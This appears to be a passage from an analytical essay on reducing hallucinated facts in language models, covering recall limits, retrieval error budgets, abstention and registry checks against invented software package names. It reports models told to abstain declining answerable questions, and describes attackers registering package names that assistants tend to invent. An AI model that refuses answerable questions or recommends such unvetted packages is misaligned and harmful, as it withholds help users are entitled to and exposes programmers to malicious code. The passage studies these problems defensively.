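More memory won't help if the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls recall the bottleneck. Its test, WikiProfile, tests the same knowledge in several ways. In one task, the model is given the passage that surrounded the fact in its source and has to complete the text, which shows whether it stored the fact at all. In other tasks, the model has to give the fact without that help, answer the question in reverse, or choose from several answers. A model that completes the passage but can't answer the question has stored the fact but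 can't use it freely.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test made up only of questions that were still difficult for models. All the answers appear in Wikipedia, which the models were very likely trained on, so missing text is unlikely to explain most of the errors. But the test doesn't distinguish between answers a model never stored and answers it stored but couldn't recall, and only the first problem calls for more memory.

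### Keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can also store facts in a database or a collection of documents and let the model look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Guo and Li point out that memory is then no longer the limiting factor. Even the 226-megabyte list of ISBNs takes up little of a computer's disk.

Their theorem gives no error rate for such a system, because the remaining errors have other causes. The model may fail to search, the search may miss the right page, the page may be wrong, or the model may misread it.

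A model that searches only when it is unsure still relies on its weights to judge when it is unsure. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models sometimes use tools when they don't need to and ignore them when they do. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but often recognise this, may work well with search. If Haiku searched every time it would otherwise have declined, and every search succeeded, it would still be wrong on the 22% of questions that it answered incorrectly from memory. Claude Fable 5 would be wrong on about the same share, so a developer could get a similar error rate from a much less knowledgeable model, although Haiku would have to search far more often.

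Searching for every question removes this dependence on the model's judgment but makes each answer slower and more expensive. The search also has to find the right page. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well, for example to understand an acronym in the question.

Suppose the search finds the right page for 95% of questions and the model misreads 2% of those pages. When the search fails, the model declines to answer half the time and gives a wrong answer the other half. Misreading then causes errors on 1.9% of questions, and failed searches cause errors on another 2.5%, for a total of 4.4%. Improving the search so that it finds 99% of pages reduces the total to about 2.5%, but most of the remaining errors come from misreading, which storing more documents in the same database won't fix.

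Instructing a model to decline when the evidence is poor can also make it decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this instruction on older OpenAI models with 50 questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered some questions where the evidence conflicted. With only 50 questions, even the two GPT-4o models' result of zero wrongly answered questions is compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%.

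Errors can be much more common when the source material is news. According to Voronoi, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. This figure covers many kinds of mistake and doesn't separate errors in the search from errors in the model's reading. It also can't be compared directly with the results for short factual questions, since summarising a news story gives a model many chances to get something wrong.

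Facts stored outside a model are easier to update than facts in its weights. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) recommends retrieval over retraining when a model's information is out of date. In its example, a model gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25%. A program compares this with the central bank's latest figure, 5%, and flags the answer. Somebody has to keep the database current, because with an old copy the program would flag the correct rate and approve the outdated one.

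Whether an external store can bring errors to zero depends on what produces the final answer. A program that only prints the title stored under an ISBN makes no errors beyond those in its catalogue, as with the question-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe. A model that writes its own summary of the same record can still add a false detail. Many claims also have no exact key to look up. A catalogue can show whether a book exists, but someone has to interpret the book to decide whether its author supported a particular reform.

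### Ruling out false claims in advance

Rules reduce the number of claims a model has to judge one by one. In a sparse universe, a rule that excludes half of the remaining non-facts saves about one bit per fact in an exact list. The rule may take effort to write, and it makes the model refuse any true claims that break it.

Software package names are a good example. Programmers usually install packages of code that others have published in a public registry, such as the Python Package Index. An AI coding assistant may tell a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation simply fails, but someone who notices that assistants often invent a certain name could register it and publish malicious code under that name.

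Suppose a registry contains one million packages, with names of up to 15 characters made from 26 letters, ten digits and a hyphen. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible names, so an exact list takes about 60 bits per package, or 7.5 megabytes in total. Even an uncompressed text file of the names would take at most 16 megabytes.

Most package names aren't random strings. If every name consisted of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be only a trillion possible names. An exact list would then take 21 bits per package, or 2.7 megabytes, plus a little space for the vocabulary. If a tenth of the real names broke this pattern, a developer could reject them or keep them on a separate list. The separate list would raise the average to about 26 bits per package and the total to 3.2 megabytes, less than half of what an exact list takes without using the pattern.

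A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would save more space, needing less than a megabyte, but it would let some invented names through. At a rate of one in a billion, it would need about 3.7 megabytes, more than the exact list that uses the naming pattern. Once rules have narrowed the possibilities enough, there is little reason to accept errors to save memory.

The full 7.5-megabyte list could also fit in a model's weights. At 2 bits per parameter, it would take about 30 million parameters, a tiny part of a large model. But the model would have to learn every name exactly and learn new ones whenever the registry changed. It is much simpler to have a program check each name before the assistant shows it to the user.

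Such a check removes every name that isn't in the registry. It can query the registry over the network, which adds a short delay, or use a local copy, which takes a few megabytes and needs regular updates. With an outdated copy, the check will reject packages published since the last update and accept ones the registry has since removed.

The program can also prevent the assistant from inventing a name by allowing it to write only characters that continue a registered name. This guarantees that the named package exists, but where the assistant would have invented a name, it can end up naming a real package that the programmer doesn't need. The assistant therefore also needs a way to report that it knows of no suitable package.

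An exact list of registered names can't show whether a package is suitable. The package may do something else, its author may have abandoned it, or it may contain malicious code. If an attacker has registered a name that assistants tend to invent, a check against the list will accept it because the package now exists. In the theorem's terms, registering the name turns a non-fact into a fact, so the check makes no error by accepting it, although the programmer wanted to know whether the package was suitable.

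A company could use a shorter list of packages that its staff have reviewed. A list of 2,000 packages would take about 17 kilobytes, and the program could reject every other name without error. This would keep out unreviewed packages, including newly registered malicious ones. The company would have to pay for the reviews and repeat them when packages change, and its programmers would have to do without unlisted packages. The assistant could still recommend an approved package that doesn't do what the programmer needs.
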